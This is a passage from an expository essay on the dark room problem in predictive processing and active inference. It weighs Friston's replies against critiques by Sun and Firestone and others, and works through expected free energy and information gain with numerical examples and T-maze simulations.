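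The same thing can happen with the room and the street. Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for each of the nine possible observations, adds one for each observation it makes, and takes the resulting proportions as its preferences. If it begins in the street and sees each of the eight sights ten times, it gives darkness a probability of 1/89, or 0.011, and each sight 11/89, or 0.124. This is almost exactly the fixed distribution that made the animal leave the dark. If the agent makes its first eighty observations in the room instead, darkness gets 81/89, or 0.91, and each sight gets 0.011. The average surprisal is then 0.09 in the room and 4.49 in the street, so the agent stays in the room only because it started there.

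So an agent can come to prefer whatever it usually gets. Sajid and colleagues define success as learning and maintaining a consistent pattern of behavior, so they count an agent that always hides in a hole as successful. They accept that hiding would be undesirable if the designer had a particular task in mind.

Friston's reply therefore works only if the preference against darkness is fixed, or at least changes much more slowly than the agent can get used to the room. Evolution could supply such a preference. But Friston also says in the dialogue that an agent's prior assumptions are updated to minimize free energy, because they are part of the model. If an animal could update its preference for light as readily as its beliefs about the weather, it could end up content in the dark. So the reply requires two kinds of prior belief, some that experience can revise and some that are fixed or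 change only over generations. Minimizing surprisal doesn't by itself determine which beliefs should be of which kind.

### Does the model have to be accurate?

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox arises mainly from a long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. They regard this belief as a legacy of cognitivism, the traditional view of thinking as computation over internal representations.

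The room and the street fit this diagnosis well. The learner came to prefer the room because its models of both places had become accurate, which left only the entropies to compare. The animal that leaves the room has a very inaccurate model, which gives darkness a probability of 0.01 in a place where the animal sees nothing else. If the animal corrected this error, it would stay. But an agent still needs some accuracy. To leave the room, it has to know where the door is, and Bruineberg and colleagues stress that an agent can keep its surprisal low only if it can predict the effects of its actions. So the diagnosis seems right about the observations an agent aims for, but much less plausible about the consequences of its actions.

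*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh's (2026) review of the textbook *Active Inference* by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022), quotes their claim that a model can't simply mimic the environment, since an agent with such a model would drift along with whatever the environment did. The model also has to specify the conditions the agent needs in order to exist. They describe the result as an optimism bias, because the agent believes that the states it prefers are the likely ones. Lundh has trouble following this, because the theory is supposed to cover bacteria too, and he doubts that a bacterium could have beliefs about how likely anything is.

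Lundh also takes up a recent restatement of the dark room objection, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Living on Earth* (2024). Godfrey-Smith writes that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. Since this would be a biological dead end, he concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

Lundh reports Friston's answer that people's generative models make a dark room an unlikely place for them to stay. He also quotes Friston's remark that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves uncertainty. Lundh adds that people often accept more uncertainty for a while to have less later, as when they build something new. He thinks the objection clearly fails, but says the theory needs a much more detailed account of what generative models contain.

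This reply counters the claim that reducing surprise would send every creature into the dark, but it is weaker against Godfrey-Smith's conclusion. Lundh says people turn on the light because their models contain preferences as well as predictions, including a preference for light over darkness and a motivation to explore by looking. Godfrey-Smith could accept this and say that these preferences are the "more" he had in mind. To answer him, a defender would have to show that a preference for light is a kind of prediction.

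## Whether prior preferences are desires under another name

Philosophers who follow David Hume explain an action by a belief and a desire together. A woman drinks water because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will quench it, and neither state would move her alone. The two also call for different responses when they don't match the world. If she finds no milk in the fridge, she should give up her belief that there is some, but her desire for milk gives her a reason to go to the shop. The most ambitious versions of predictive processing replace both states with a single kind, the prediction. Their defenders therefore have to show that a preference for light is a prediction and not a renamed desire.

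Preferences can clearly get an animal out of the dark room, as they did for the animal that gave darkness a probability of 0.01. It is much less clear that minimizing surprise explains why it left, since an animal that gives darkness a probability of 0.9 follows the same rule and stays. The two animals behave differently because they start with different probabilities, and the rule doesn't explain where those probabilities come from.

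### False or trivially true

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone consider the plainest form of Friston's reply, that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms and leave to make the prediction come true. They accept that, on this account, leaving does minimize prediction error. But they worry that the same move would explain anything, and they compare it with a dispute from the 1950s.

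The behaviorist B. F. Skinner hoped to explain all human behavior by reinforcement, in which rewards make a behavior more frequent. Noam Chomsky listed things people do without any obvious reward, such as talking to themselves, making music in private and, as children, imitating the sounds of cars. Skinner claimed that such people reinforce themselves, because talking to oneself feels rewarding. Chomsky answered that this is false if talking to oneself isn't rewarding, and trivially true if anything people do counts as rewarding.

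Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for self-prediction. If people don't really predict how long they will stay in rooms, the explanation is false. If "predict" covers whatever they go on to do, any behavior can be explained this way. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

In the ordinary sense of "predict", the explanation looks false. A prisoner ten years into a sentence can predict with near certainty that he will wake in his cell tomorrow, and he may still want to leave as much as ever. A defender could say that he also predicts his freedom at some deeper level. But that prediction would have survived ten years of contrary evidence, unlike the predictions that perception relies on, which are useful because they change with the evidence.

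Clark had conceded part of the other half of the dilemma in his 2017 paper on novelty. He cites L. Brown's 1981 proof that any behavior is optimal under some set of prior beliefs, however bizarre. He also asks whether people expect a constant supply of food halfway through a famine. He answers that "expecting food" is shorthand for a web of processes in which the brain predicts the state of the body together with the state of the world, and structures below the cortex raise the precision of the error signals that matter for survival. This claim isn't trivial, since neuroscientists could discover that these structures do something else. But on Clark's account, the animal gets to its food more because these structures favor biologically valuable signals than because it reduces error as such.

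Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that the charge of triviality also applies to ordinary psychology, which would explain a gift to charity by a goal such as keeping a good reputation. They say such explanations also tend to be circular, since people turn out to do charitable things because they want to act charitably. They think predictive processing can do better because it describes how people learn their goals.

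The counter-charge is fair, and Sun and Firestone acknowledged in their rejoinder that belief-desire psychology faces similar objections. "She wanted to" explains little in either theory. But this helps predictive processing less than it seems to, because psychologists who treat desires as basic haven't promised to derive them from anything simpler. That promise is a large part of predictive processing's appeal.

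### Acting on a prediction or revising it

If a thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking, she can remove the prediction error by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Sun and Firestone ask why she should drink, when dropping the prediction may well be easier than finding water. One answer is that she can't drop certain predictions, whatever the evidence. Such a prediction would have to specify something she can do. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to act on, but "I drink water when I'm thirsty" might work.

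Klein's chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) develops the difficulty using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. People go without food or drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, keep a religious fast, or are on hunger strike, and they seem to do so by revising what they predict about themselves. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum restate the argument in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). The woman's prediction has to resist revision to explain why she drinks, but it has to change to explain how she learns that drinking is no longer worth it. Under Bayes' rule, a long thirst without water is itself evidence against "I drink when I'm thirsty", just as hungry hours in the dark room made further hunger less surprising, so the rule can't explain why the prediction resists revision in one case and changes in the other.

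A defender could add exceptions to the prediction: she drinks when she is thirsty, unless the water is contaminated, or she is fasting, or she is on hunger strike. The list would have no end, and it would include things nobody is born knowing about, such as fasting rituals. Sun and Firestone add that after enough exceptions the prediction merely describes what people do. A theory with separate desires handles such cases more easily, because when the woman learns that the tap water is contaminated, she can come to prefer bottled drinks without changing her other beliefs. As Lewis put it, "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief).

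Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that how strongly an expectation resists revision depends on precision. In the bath example, if the expectation is far more precise than the signal from the skin, the bather barely revises it and has to remove nearly all of the mismatch by running the cold tap. If the signal is far more precise, the bather mostly accepts that the water is hot.

Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, while others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a political expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the expectation of food. The process can also reverse, as when a child who sees herself as a math whiz discovers that she isn't very good at math and lowers her expectation. Something like a goal then becomes something like a belief. They call the result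 controlled optimism, because the agent expects good outcomes firmly enough to pursue them, but not so firmly that it ignores repeated disappointment.

This answers Klein's argument in its simplest form. A prediction that is firm today can give way tomorrow, so it doesn't need an endless list of exceptions. But the reply explains the hunger striker only if someone can measure the precisions without looking at whether she eats. Otherwise the theorist can say that politics had the higher precision if she holds out, and that hunger did if she gives in. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite research on placebos, which comes closer to an independent check. Experimenters change how confident people are that a treatment will relieve their pain, and the relief changes too. Van de Cruys and colleagues offer no comparable measurement for hunger strikes.

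A further difficulty is that "precision" is ambiguous. Clark says that it reflects an error signal's "importance or reliability", which are very different things. A hunger striker's hunger signals are completely reliable, so reliability gives her no reason to turn them down. She turns them down because something else is more important to her, which is what most people mean by wanting something more. Junker and colleagues make the related point that if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, the explanation of its action contains a second agent, with its own desires, that does the adjusting.

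Junker and colleagues also use the case of a donkey midway between two equally attractive bales of hay, and ask how an agent that has only predictions could choose when both options have the same precision. This objection is weaker, because a donkey that wants both bales equally is just as stuck. They themselves suggest that the donkey might need intentions in addition to its beliefs and desires.

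### The Homeostatic Room

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an optimistic bias leads people out of the dark corners of the world. An animal that keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine will keep looking for food. As further evidence of this optimism, they cite people's tendency to rate their own competence above average, and studies that seem to link depression with greater realism and weaker motivation. Neither finding shows that optimistic predictions cause action. People can overrate their competence without acting on it, and depression would also be linked to weak motivation if it weakened people's desires.

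In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a dark room that has an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. They call it the Homeostatic Room. An agent that expected only to stay in good bodily condition should love it, but they think a person probably wouldn't stay.

With a feeding drip in the room, the animal born expecting to be hungry in one hour out of twenty is never hungry there. An hour in the room then has a surprisal of only 0.05, against 2.13 in the street, so the animal goes back to the room and stays. Hunger drove it out earlier only because the room had no food.

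A defender can extend the optimistic predictions beyond the body, so that people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone agree that this might get people out of even the Homeostatic Room, but they object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation where someone else would predict a feast with friends. Evolution can't define what counts as optimistic for the ascetic either, because she has turned away from much of what it favored. So with each optimistic prediction, the defender brings back a desire that predictions were meant to replace.

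This objection is partly about terminology, and a defender could drop the disputed term. The calculation for the animal that gave darkness a probability of 0.01 required a number, but not an optimistic one. The defender would still have to explain why the ascetic's distribution peaks at solitude without saying that she wants to be alone. Van de Cruys and colleagues can appeal to habit and upbringing, which would explain some cases but not that of an ascetic who grew up among feasts and left.

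### Predictions that people try to make false

Sun and Firestone also describe someone who predicts, before an evening out, that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions produce the actions that make them true, this prediction should make the person drink more, and their friends, who now also predict the drinking, should encourage it.

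Suppose the person gives drinking too much a probability of 0.8. The surprisal is then 0.22 for drinking too much and 1.61 for stopping in time, so someone who acted only to reduce surprisal under this forecast would drink too much. Sun and Firestone point out that pessimists rarely act this way. People who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one, and people who expect their candidate to lose don't start canvassing for the opponent.

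Sun and Firestone consider two ways to defend the theory. Perhaps people don't know their own predictions, and the person going out predicts a sober evening without realizing it. Or perhaps the person actually predicts that they will either drink too much or prevent it. Sun and Firestone think the first defense involves an implausible degree of self-ignorance. The second lets the theorist choose which alternatives the prediction includes, and neither defense clearly helps with the crash or the election.

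Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest a better answer in *Controlled Optimism*. They say that precise predictions about the body's own position and movement are what engage action. A forecast about share prices isn't of this kind, so it moves no muscles. This explains why pessimists don't cause crashes, but not why someone who expects to drink too much on a night out leaves their cash at home. Something besides the forecast is needed to turn it into movements that make it less likely to come true.

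Models that score plans by expected free energy can handle the case because they store what the agent expects separately from what it prefers. Suppose the person's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to a sober evening. They expect to drink too much with probability 0.8 if they take all their cash and 0.2 if they leave it at home. The risk is 1.91 for taking the cash and 0.14 for leaving it, so they leave it at home. Pessimistic predictions are therefore a serious objection to any theory that uses a single prediction to represent both expectations and preferences, but not to a theory that uses a separate distribution for each.

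### Two distributions in one agent

Junker and colleagues argue that writers on predictive processing have been defending two different theories without noticing. The first, which they call optimistic, explains action by firm and favorable predictions. In the second, which they call preference predictive processing and trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, agents score plans by expected free energy. Junker and colleagues think that only the optimistic theory explains action without desires, though critics and defenders alike assumed that both do.

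They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns that every place is blue and stores this in the part of its model that links locations to observations. Its preferences are stored in a separate list, which doesn't change. Suppose the list gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. After a thousand blue observations, the agent is practically certain that the next one will be blue, yet under its preferences that observation still has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. The agent expects blue but still wants red. It uses its preferences to choose plans and doesn't revise them in response to evidence about the world, so they work as desires do in Hume's account.

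Defenders have described such preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that whether one works as a belief or a desire depends on how the rest of the system uses it. This seems right. A theorist can call the same list of numbers a prior or a reward without changing what the agent does, so neither name settles whether the numbers work as a belief or a desire, which depends on how the agent revises them.

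If experience revises preferences in the same way as beliefs, the difference between the two disappears. To make fun of agents that learn to prefer whatever they usually get, Junker and colleagues imagine one in an Italian village with a single restaurant. It has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it orders spaghetti more and more, and happily eats it for the rest of its life. Unlike people, this agent can't end up liking one dish while expecting another. People also often know after a single bite whether they like something.

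Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can't be both parsimonious and universal. If it includes only belief-like states, it fails to explain part of human action. It can explain more by adding states that work as desires. Some defenders hope to avoid this tradeoff by appealing to the free-energy principle, which they take to imply that goals and rewards don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on how one reads the principle. If it means only that anything which persists looks as if it minimizes free energy, then it doesn't specify what goes on inside, and an animal with desires satisfies it as well as one without.

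In the models that best explain why an animal leaves the dark room, prior preferences are desires under another name. A defender of predictive processing might still hope to show that desires are a kind of probability distribution, much as chemists showed that water is H₂O. That would be a discovery about desires, but it would not show that people lack them.

### Art, play and thrill-seeking

Preferences for food, company and light don't obviously explain why people seek out surprise itself. Clark thinks this is the hardest form of the dark room problem. A theory may explain why agents avoid death and boredom but still allow only modest exploration, enough to improve later predictions, while people seem to value novelty and growth for their own sake.

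Some theorists have tried to solve the dark room problem by giving the agent a different goal, such as predicting successfully as much as possible or steadily getting better at predicting. Clark argues that every goal defined purely in terms of information can be satisfied in some dull environment, much like the dark room. An agent that maximizes successful prediction could spend its life arranging colored tiles into larger and larger patterns and learning to predict each one. An agent that seeks steady improvement could spend its life in a dark room with a monitor that supplies an endless series of puzzles, each just hard enough to keep it improving.

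Clark's own solution is culture. People live among music, mathematics, fashion and sport, and these traditions keep changing what there is to predict. A pianist learns to predict complex melodies better, but other people keep writing new ones. Clark even says that social and intellectual history provides most of the explanation of the modern mind. Culture plausibly explains why people keep encountering new things, but it explains less well why they want them, since the existence of a new melody doesn't explain why a pianist wants to learn it. Relying more on culture also leaves less for the minimization of prediction error to explain.

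In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone describe behavior that better prediction can't explain. People replay a favorite song they know by heart. A terminally ill patient finally takes the trip they have always wanted to take, with little time left to use anything they learn on it. Seth and colleagues had replied to the original article that leaving the dark room increases prediction error only in the short term, but the patient won't live long enough to benefit from a later reduction. A fixed preference for the trip would easily explain it, though that explanation again relies on the preference rather than on better prediction.

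In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) recast the problem as the "enlightened room problem", which is how an agent limited to the possibilities in its own model could do anything truly new. They grant that a predictive agent can escape a dark room only if it believes it should. They simulated agents in a 100 × 100 grid with 250 rewards scattered at random. Each agent started in the middle, could see only its own square and the eight around it, and had 100 moves to reach the edge and collect what rewards it could.

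Constant and colleagues ran 100 agents in each of four conditions. In the undisturbed condition, 99% of the agents went straight to the edge in a single direction, and on average they took 50 moves and collected 2.98 rewards. In the other conditions, the experimenters disturbed the agents' beliefs about where their moves would lead, moved the rewards around, or did both. These agents took much more varied paths, but they needed more moves and collected fewer rewards. With both disturbances, they averaged 58 moves and 2.18 rewards. Of the 300 agents in these conditions, Constant and colleagues single out one that took a more varied route and still collected three rewards in 50 moves, the undisturbed average.

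Every agent in the simulation also had a strong built-in aversion to the square it was standing on, so that it would not stay put. The simulation therefore can't show that minimizing surprise makes an agent leave a room, and it wasn't designed to. It shows that random changes make paths more varied, usually with some drawback, but this is far from explaining why a person would want to write a poem.

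### Does a framework have to be falsifiable?

Some defenders answer the charge of triviality by saying that the free-energy principle is a framework, so it makes no sense to ask for evidence against it. Sun and Firestone quote an interview in which falsifiable hypotheses are described as "a hangover from classical inference", and they call this "a little too clever". Reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that reinforcement explains everything about people is falsifiable, and it turned out to be wrong. So they ask for which mental phenomena free energy is a useful framework.

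They also ask why anyone should describe the mind in terms of free energy. Skinner at least had a reason to talk only about reinforcement, because he thought explanations in terms of inner mental states were unscientific. If free energy just redescribes the mind, it is one of many unfalsifiable ways to do so. This is a good reply, and the comparison with the principle of least action doesn't answer it, because physicists can usually work out the forces on a ball without first looking at its path. To explain where an animal goes, a theorist likewise needs to know its preferences without first looking at where it goes.

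Unlike defenders who call predictive processing a framework, Van de Cruys and colleagues say it is highly testable. Once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and the expectations it needs to survive there, everything else it does must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. This would be a severe test if someone carried it out. But people don't need hunger strikes or roller coasters to survive, so the theorist would also have to derive a person's preference for them from that person's history before seeing what the person did. Sun and Firestone complain that neither 2020 reply specifies what result should lower confidence in the theory.

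More recent work suggests that the complaint still applies to many studies. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, reports that reviews have found mixed support for predictive coding and active inference, partly because vague terms make the claims hard to refute. She gives anxiety as an example. Anxious people may have overly precise expectations of threat that bodily signals fail to correct, or their brains may give those signals too little precision. If they do worse on a test of how well they sense their heartbeat, either explanation fits the result. Samara warns that researchers can explain away failed predictions by invoking precision afterwards.

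She proposes that researchers state in advance what the brain predicts and over what period, how they will measure error, which kind of precision they mean, and how the error gets reduced. She also asks them to name a result that would favor a rival explanation. For anxiety, the first explanation implies that changing people's expectations of threat should have a larger effect than changing the quality of the bodily signal, and the second implies the reverse. She cites two brain-imaging experiments by Tabas and von Kriegstein as meeting this standard. They compared the expectations listeners formed from repeated sounds with those they formed from instructions. A combination of the two fitted responses in the auditory pathway better than either did alone.

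Studies like these can support particular claims about perception, but they don't test the claim that all motivation is prediction. It would be hard to design a dark room test of that claim, since a preference for light and a reward for light often lead an animal to the same place. Even a model that predicted every move might have the mechanism wrong, as Klein (2020) points out in *Predictive Processing*. He imagines someone who opens their front door and sees an elephant. If the higher levels of the brain receive only an error signal, that signal can be very small, but the brain then needs many guesses to find the right answer. With a thousand equally likely objects and only a yes or no to each guess, it would need about 500 guesses on average, while a ten-bit signal could identify the elephant at once. But an error signal rich enough to do that needs at least as much bandwidth as sending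 the elephant's description directly. Klein accepts that sending errors can still be worthwhile, for example in controlling movement, where quick feedback may matter more than bandwidth. He doubts that it always is, because an animal facing an approaching lion can't wait for its errors to shrink.

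## Expected free energy and the value of information

The agents that most convincingly escape the dark room keep their preferences in a separate list and score plans by expected free energy. So far only the part of the score that concerns preferences has mattered, but the score also favors plans from which the agent expects to learn something. Many defenders of active inference think this explains curiosity, which a fixed preference for food or light does not.

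### Scoring a plan in advance

Variational free energy depends on an observation. The program that forecasts printer jams could calculate its free energy, 1.90 and then 1.61, only because the printer had already jammed. An agent choosing between plans hasn't observed their results yet, but it can use its model to work out what it would probably observe under each plan and average over those observations.

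Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score of a plan π at one future moment as

G(π) = average of [ln q(s | π) − ln P*(o, s)]

The average is over the observations o and hidden states s that the agent expects under the plan. The term q(s | π) is what the agent expects to believe about the hidden state just before the new observation, and P* is a version of the agent's model in which its preferred observations are probable. For a plan with several steps, the agent sums the scores up to some final step and favors plans with low totals.

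P*(o, s) is the preferred probability of the observation, P*(o), times q(s | o, π), which is what the agent would believe after making that observation. Substituting this gives

G(π) = average of [−ln P*(o)] − average of [ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)]

The term before the minus sign is the average surprisal of the expected observations under the agent's preferences. The term after it is the information gain, the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. This is Itti and Baldi's Bayesian surprise, averaged over observations that haven't happened yet. Because the formula subtracts information gain, a plan expected to yield more information gets a better score.

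The other standard form is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)] + average of H[P(o | s)]

The two agree because information is symmetric. On average, an observation reduces uncertainty about the hidden state by as much as knowing the hidden state would reduce uncertainty about the observation. So the information gain equals the entropy of the expected observations minus the ambiguity. Subtracting this gain from the average surprisal gives the average surprisal minus the entropy, plus the ambiguity. The average surprisal minus the entropy is the risk, so the result is risk plus ambiguity.

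This argument assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If it only approximates the rule, the two forms can differ, because the agent may overestimate or underestimate how much it can learn from an observation. They can also differ if the agent has preferences about hidden states. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) defines risk in terms of such preferences, which makes risk plus ambiguity an upper bound on the other form. Different hidden states can produce the same observations, so the risk over states can be larger than the risk over observations.

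### A dark room, a noisy screen and a coin

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and an agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The agent has one move, which it can use to sit in a dark room that it knows completely, watch a screen that turns red or green at random, or lift the cup. It might observe darkness, red, green, heads or tails, and its preferences are flat, meaning that it gives each of these five observations a preferred probability of 1/5. Each observation therefore has a surprisal of ln 5, or 1.61, under its preferences.

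| Option | Average surprisal under preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Noisy screen | 1.61 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Lifting the cup | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Lifting the cup gives the agent ln 2 nats of information, or about 0.69, because it settles a question with two equally likely answers. The screen is as unpredictable as the coin, but the agent learns nothing by watching it because its color depends on nothing the agent could find out about. An agent that always takes the plan with the lowest score will lift the cup. One that chooses by a softmax of the negative scores will lift it half the time and choose each of the other two plans a quarter of the time.

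The screen gets this ranking only if the agent knows that the screen is random. An agent that wrongly took red as proof of heads would assign the screen an information gain of 0.69. The screen would then score 0.92 by the first formula, the same as the cup, while risk plus ambiguity would still give 1.61.

Now suppose the agent has lifted the cup and found heads. If nobody touches the coin, lifting the cup again would teach it nothing, and all three options score 1.61. Curiosity got the agent out of the dark room but gives it no reason to stay out once it has nothing left to learn, so even a slight preference for darkness would now send it back. But if there is a 10% chance that somebody has turned the coin over since the agent looked, lifting the cup again is worth 0.33 nats. An agent that has only curiosity therefore stays out of the room for as long as the world keeps changing in ways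 it can discover. This clarifies the role of culture in Clark's argument, since new music and new fashions keep supplying things to learn.

Information also trades off against preferences at a fixed rate. Before seeing the coin, the agent will choose the cup over the room unless its preferred probability for darkness is more than twice that for each side of the coin. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* describes the general pattern, in which information decides between plans that satisfy preferences about equally well. With flat preferences, the score reduces to information gain alone. Sajid and colleagues identify this special case with optimal Bayesian design, the statistical theory of choosing the experiment expected to teach the most. Removing the information gain instead leaves ordinary expected utility, with log preferences as the utilities.

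The coin is a hidden state, but an agent can also be uncertain about the probabilities in its own model. Writers on active inference often call information about these probabilities "novelty". For the agent that learned about the room and the street by counting, the first look at the room is worth 0.37 nats of information about how probable each observation is there. After a hundred dark looks at the room, another is worth only 0.03 nats, and after a hundred looks at the street, another is worth about 0.04. An unfamiliar dark room is therefore worth a visit, but the novelty of both places wears off.

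### Variety without information

An earlier attempt to explain exploration through surprise minimization used a simpler score. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues accept Friston's reply to the dark room problem but think it doesn't explain why people go to exhibitions by artists they have never heard of.

They answer that an agent picks the plan whose likely outcomes diverge least from the outcomes it desires. This divergence is called the risk, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing the sum of the outcomes' expected utility and their entropy. In their example, people should want variety when buying chocolate bars but not when buying cars. If someone likes two chocolate bars equally, their preferences are fifty-fifty, so always buying the same bar has a risk of 0.69 and choosing at random each time has a risk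 of 0. If the same person's preferences between two cars are 0.95 and 0.05, always choosing the favorite has a risk of only 0.05, and choosing at random has a risk of 0.83.

This gets the agent out of the dark room, but it rewards variety whether or not there is anything to learn. In the coin example, the risk is 0.92 for both the screen and the cup, so the agent is indifferent between them. Once it knows that the coin shows heads, the risk of looking again rises to 1.61 and the screen has the best score, so the fully informed agent stays out of the dark room by watching noise. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the states their agent seeks as "new and informative", but their formula only guarantees that the agent will visit many states. They also say that the theory as it stands can't explain all higher pursuits, such as the appreciation of fine art.

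### The T-maze

A 2015 simulation by Friston and others has become the standard demonstration of curiosity in active inference. The agent starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. The lower arm holds a cue that points to the reward. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes a version in which the agent can't leave an upper arm once it has entered, so a wrong guess is final. An agent that scores plans by expected free energy reads the cue first, then enters the arm it indicates.

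The agent visits the cue because of the information term. An agent that scores fixed sequences of moves by expected reward alone has no reason to make the detour, because "cue, then left" finds the reward half the time, and so does "left". Sajid and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in the maze. Agents that maximized expected utility went for the reward without using the cue, those that maximized information gain explored for its own sake, and those that minimized expected free energy used the information to reach the reward.

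When the reward stays in the same arm from one trial to the next, the detour to the cue stops being worthwhile. In a simulation reported in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, the agent stopped visiting the cue after enough trials and went directly to the reward. As with the coin, there was eventually nothing left to learn, but here the agent had a preference that then determined what it did.

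*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compares agents in a T-maze with and without the information term. Over 200 episodes, agents with the term always visited the cue and found the reward. Agents without it never visited the cue, and they found the reward in 48% or 52% of episodes, depending on which of two planning methods they used.

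The T-maze result shows that an information term is enough to produce exploration, but it doesn't show that exploration needs one. Suppose the reward is worth 1 and the empty arm −1. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, while reading the cue and going wherever it points is worth 1. An agent that can consider this conditional plan will read the cue even if it places no value on information itself. The agents without an information term failed because their planning methods couldn't take account of how they would react to the cue.

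Two further experiments by Nuijten and colleagues support this. In their "Reactivity Maze", one of two locations is the correct goal, and a cue reveals which. When the agent leaves the cue, it lands at a random location, so the right next move depends on where it landed. The agent can also settle for a safe state worth a third of the full reward. Standard planning by expected free energy, which scores fixed sequences of actions, visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the correct goal in 61%. A method called sophisticated inference, which considers how the agent would respond to each possible observation, always visited the cue and succeeded 94% of the time. The method that Nuijten and colleagues propose, which also lets each move depend on where the agent is, succeeded every time. All three methods valued information, but the standard planner often skipped the cue because it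 couldn't plan to adapt its later moves.

In the other experiment, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around them. Agents with and without the information term succeeded in 89% of episodes, and those without it took fewer steps on average, about 27 compared with 31. The agents came across the key and the door as they moved around, so they didn't need a separate reason to look for them. Nuijten and colleagues call their information terms necessary for information-seeking, but that holds only for the planning methods they compared, and for tasks where the useful information is somewhere the agent would otherwise have no reason to go.

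### Curiosity as a long-run strategy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), use expected free energy to answer Sun and Firestone. They argue that leaving a dark room raises prediction error only in the short term. An agent has to know how the world works to keep its error low over a long period, so minimizing future surprise requires being curious now.

In its plain form, this argument fails for the dark room itself, because an agent that already predicts the room perfectly cannot do better by exploring. Exploration can help only if the agent still has some surprisal to remove, for example because hunger stays surprising. The agent then explores to find food, and a preference again explains most of its behavior.

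Where there is something to gain, the answer depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that moving to a new town adds 20 nats to an animal's surprisal while it learns its way around, and afterwards lowers its surprisal by half a nat an hour. The reduction makes up for the initial increase after forty hours, so the animal should stay if it minimizes surprisal over a day and move if it minimizes it over a week. Sun and Firestone accept that a dark room might be only a local minimum, with less surprisal than its surroundings but more than somewhere further off, and that long-run minimization could then recommend leaving. But they ask whether the minimization is supposed to happen over a day, a lifetime or the whole history of the species. Seth and colleagues refer only to long horizons and extended sequences, which a theorist could adjust to fit nearly anything an animal does.

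In a simulation, the programmer has to choose how far ahead the agent plans. Nuijten and colleagues gave their agents a horizon of four moves in the T-maze, three in the Reactivity Maze and twenty in the search for the key. They also point out that an agent needs a longer horizon to gather information if it must move between neighboring squares than if it can jump, as other versions allow. The objection therefore applies to explanations of what people do, because nobody has measured a person's horizon independently of the behavior it is meant to explain. It doesn't apply to any particular model, since anyone can look up the model's horizon.

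Seth and colleagues also make their case mathematically. They say that minimizing surprise over the long run means minimizing expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards information. This term doesn't depend on whether the information will be useful later. The agent with the coin had one move and flat preferences, so knowing how the coin had landed could never help it, but it lifted the cup anyway. If agents explored only to improve their predictions, they should stop when there is no time left to use the improvement, but agents that minimize expected free energy keep exploring.

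Oddly, this means the formula handles one of Sun and Firestone's cases better than the argument for it does. Expected free energy assigns value to what the terminally ill patient learns on the trip, even if there is little time to use it. It doesn't explain the appeal of a favorite song that someone knows by heart, since there is nothing left to learn from it. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry "in the details". Like other defenders, they answer that the free-energy principle is a framework.

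Sun and Firestone anticipated the appeal to exploration in their original article. They granted that some behavior reduces error in the long run, but denied that all behavior does. The expected free energy of a plan doesn't refute this, because it gives an agent two reasons to act, to satisfy its preferences and to gain information. Anything people do for neither reason is still unexplained. Minimizing surprise explains what they do to gain information only if the information term follows from minimizing surprise.

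### Where the information term comes from

Expected free energy is usually justified by an argument from consistency. If an agent is bound to minimize free energy, it must also expect to choose plans that will minimize it in the future, because an agent that expected otherwise would choose plans that fail to minimize it. So it should score each plan by the free energy the plan will lead to. Millidge and colleagues accept this reasoning for the sake of argument, but they question whether the free energy a plan will lead to equals expected free energy.

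They propose a more direct extension, the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = average of [ln q(s | o, π) − ln P*(o, s)]

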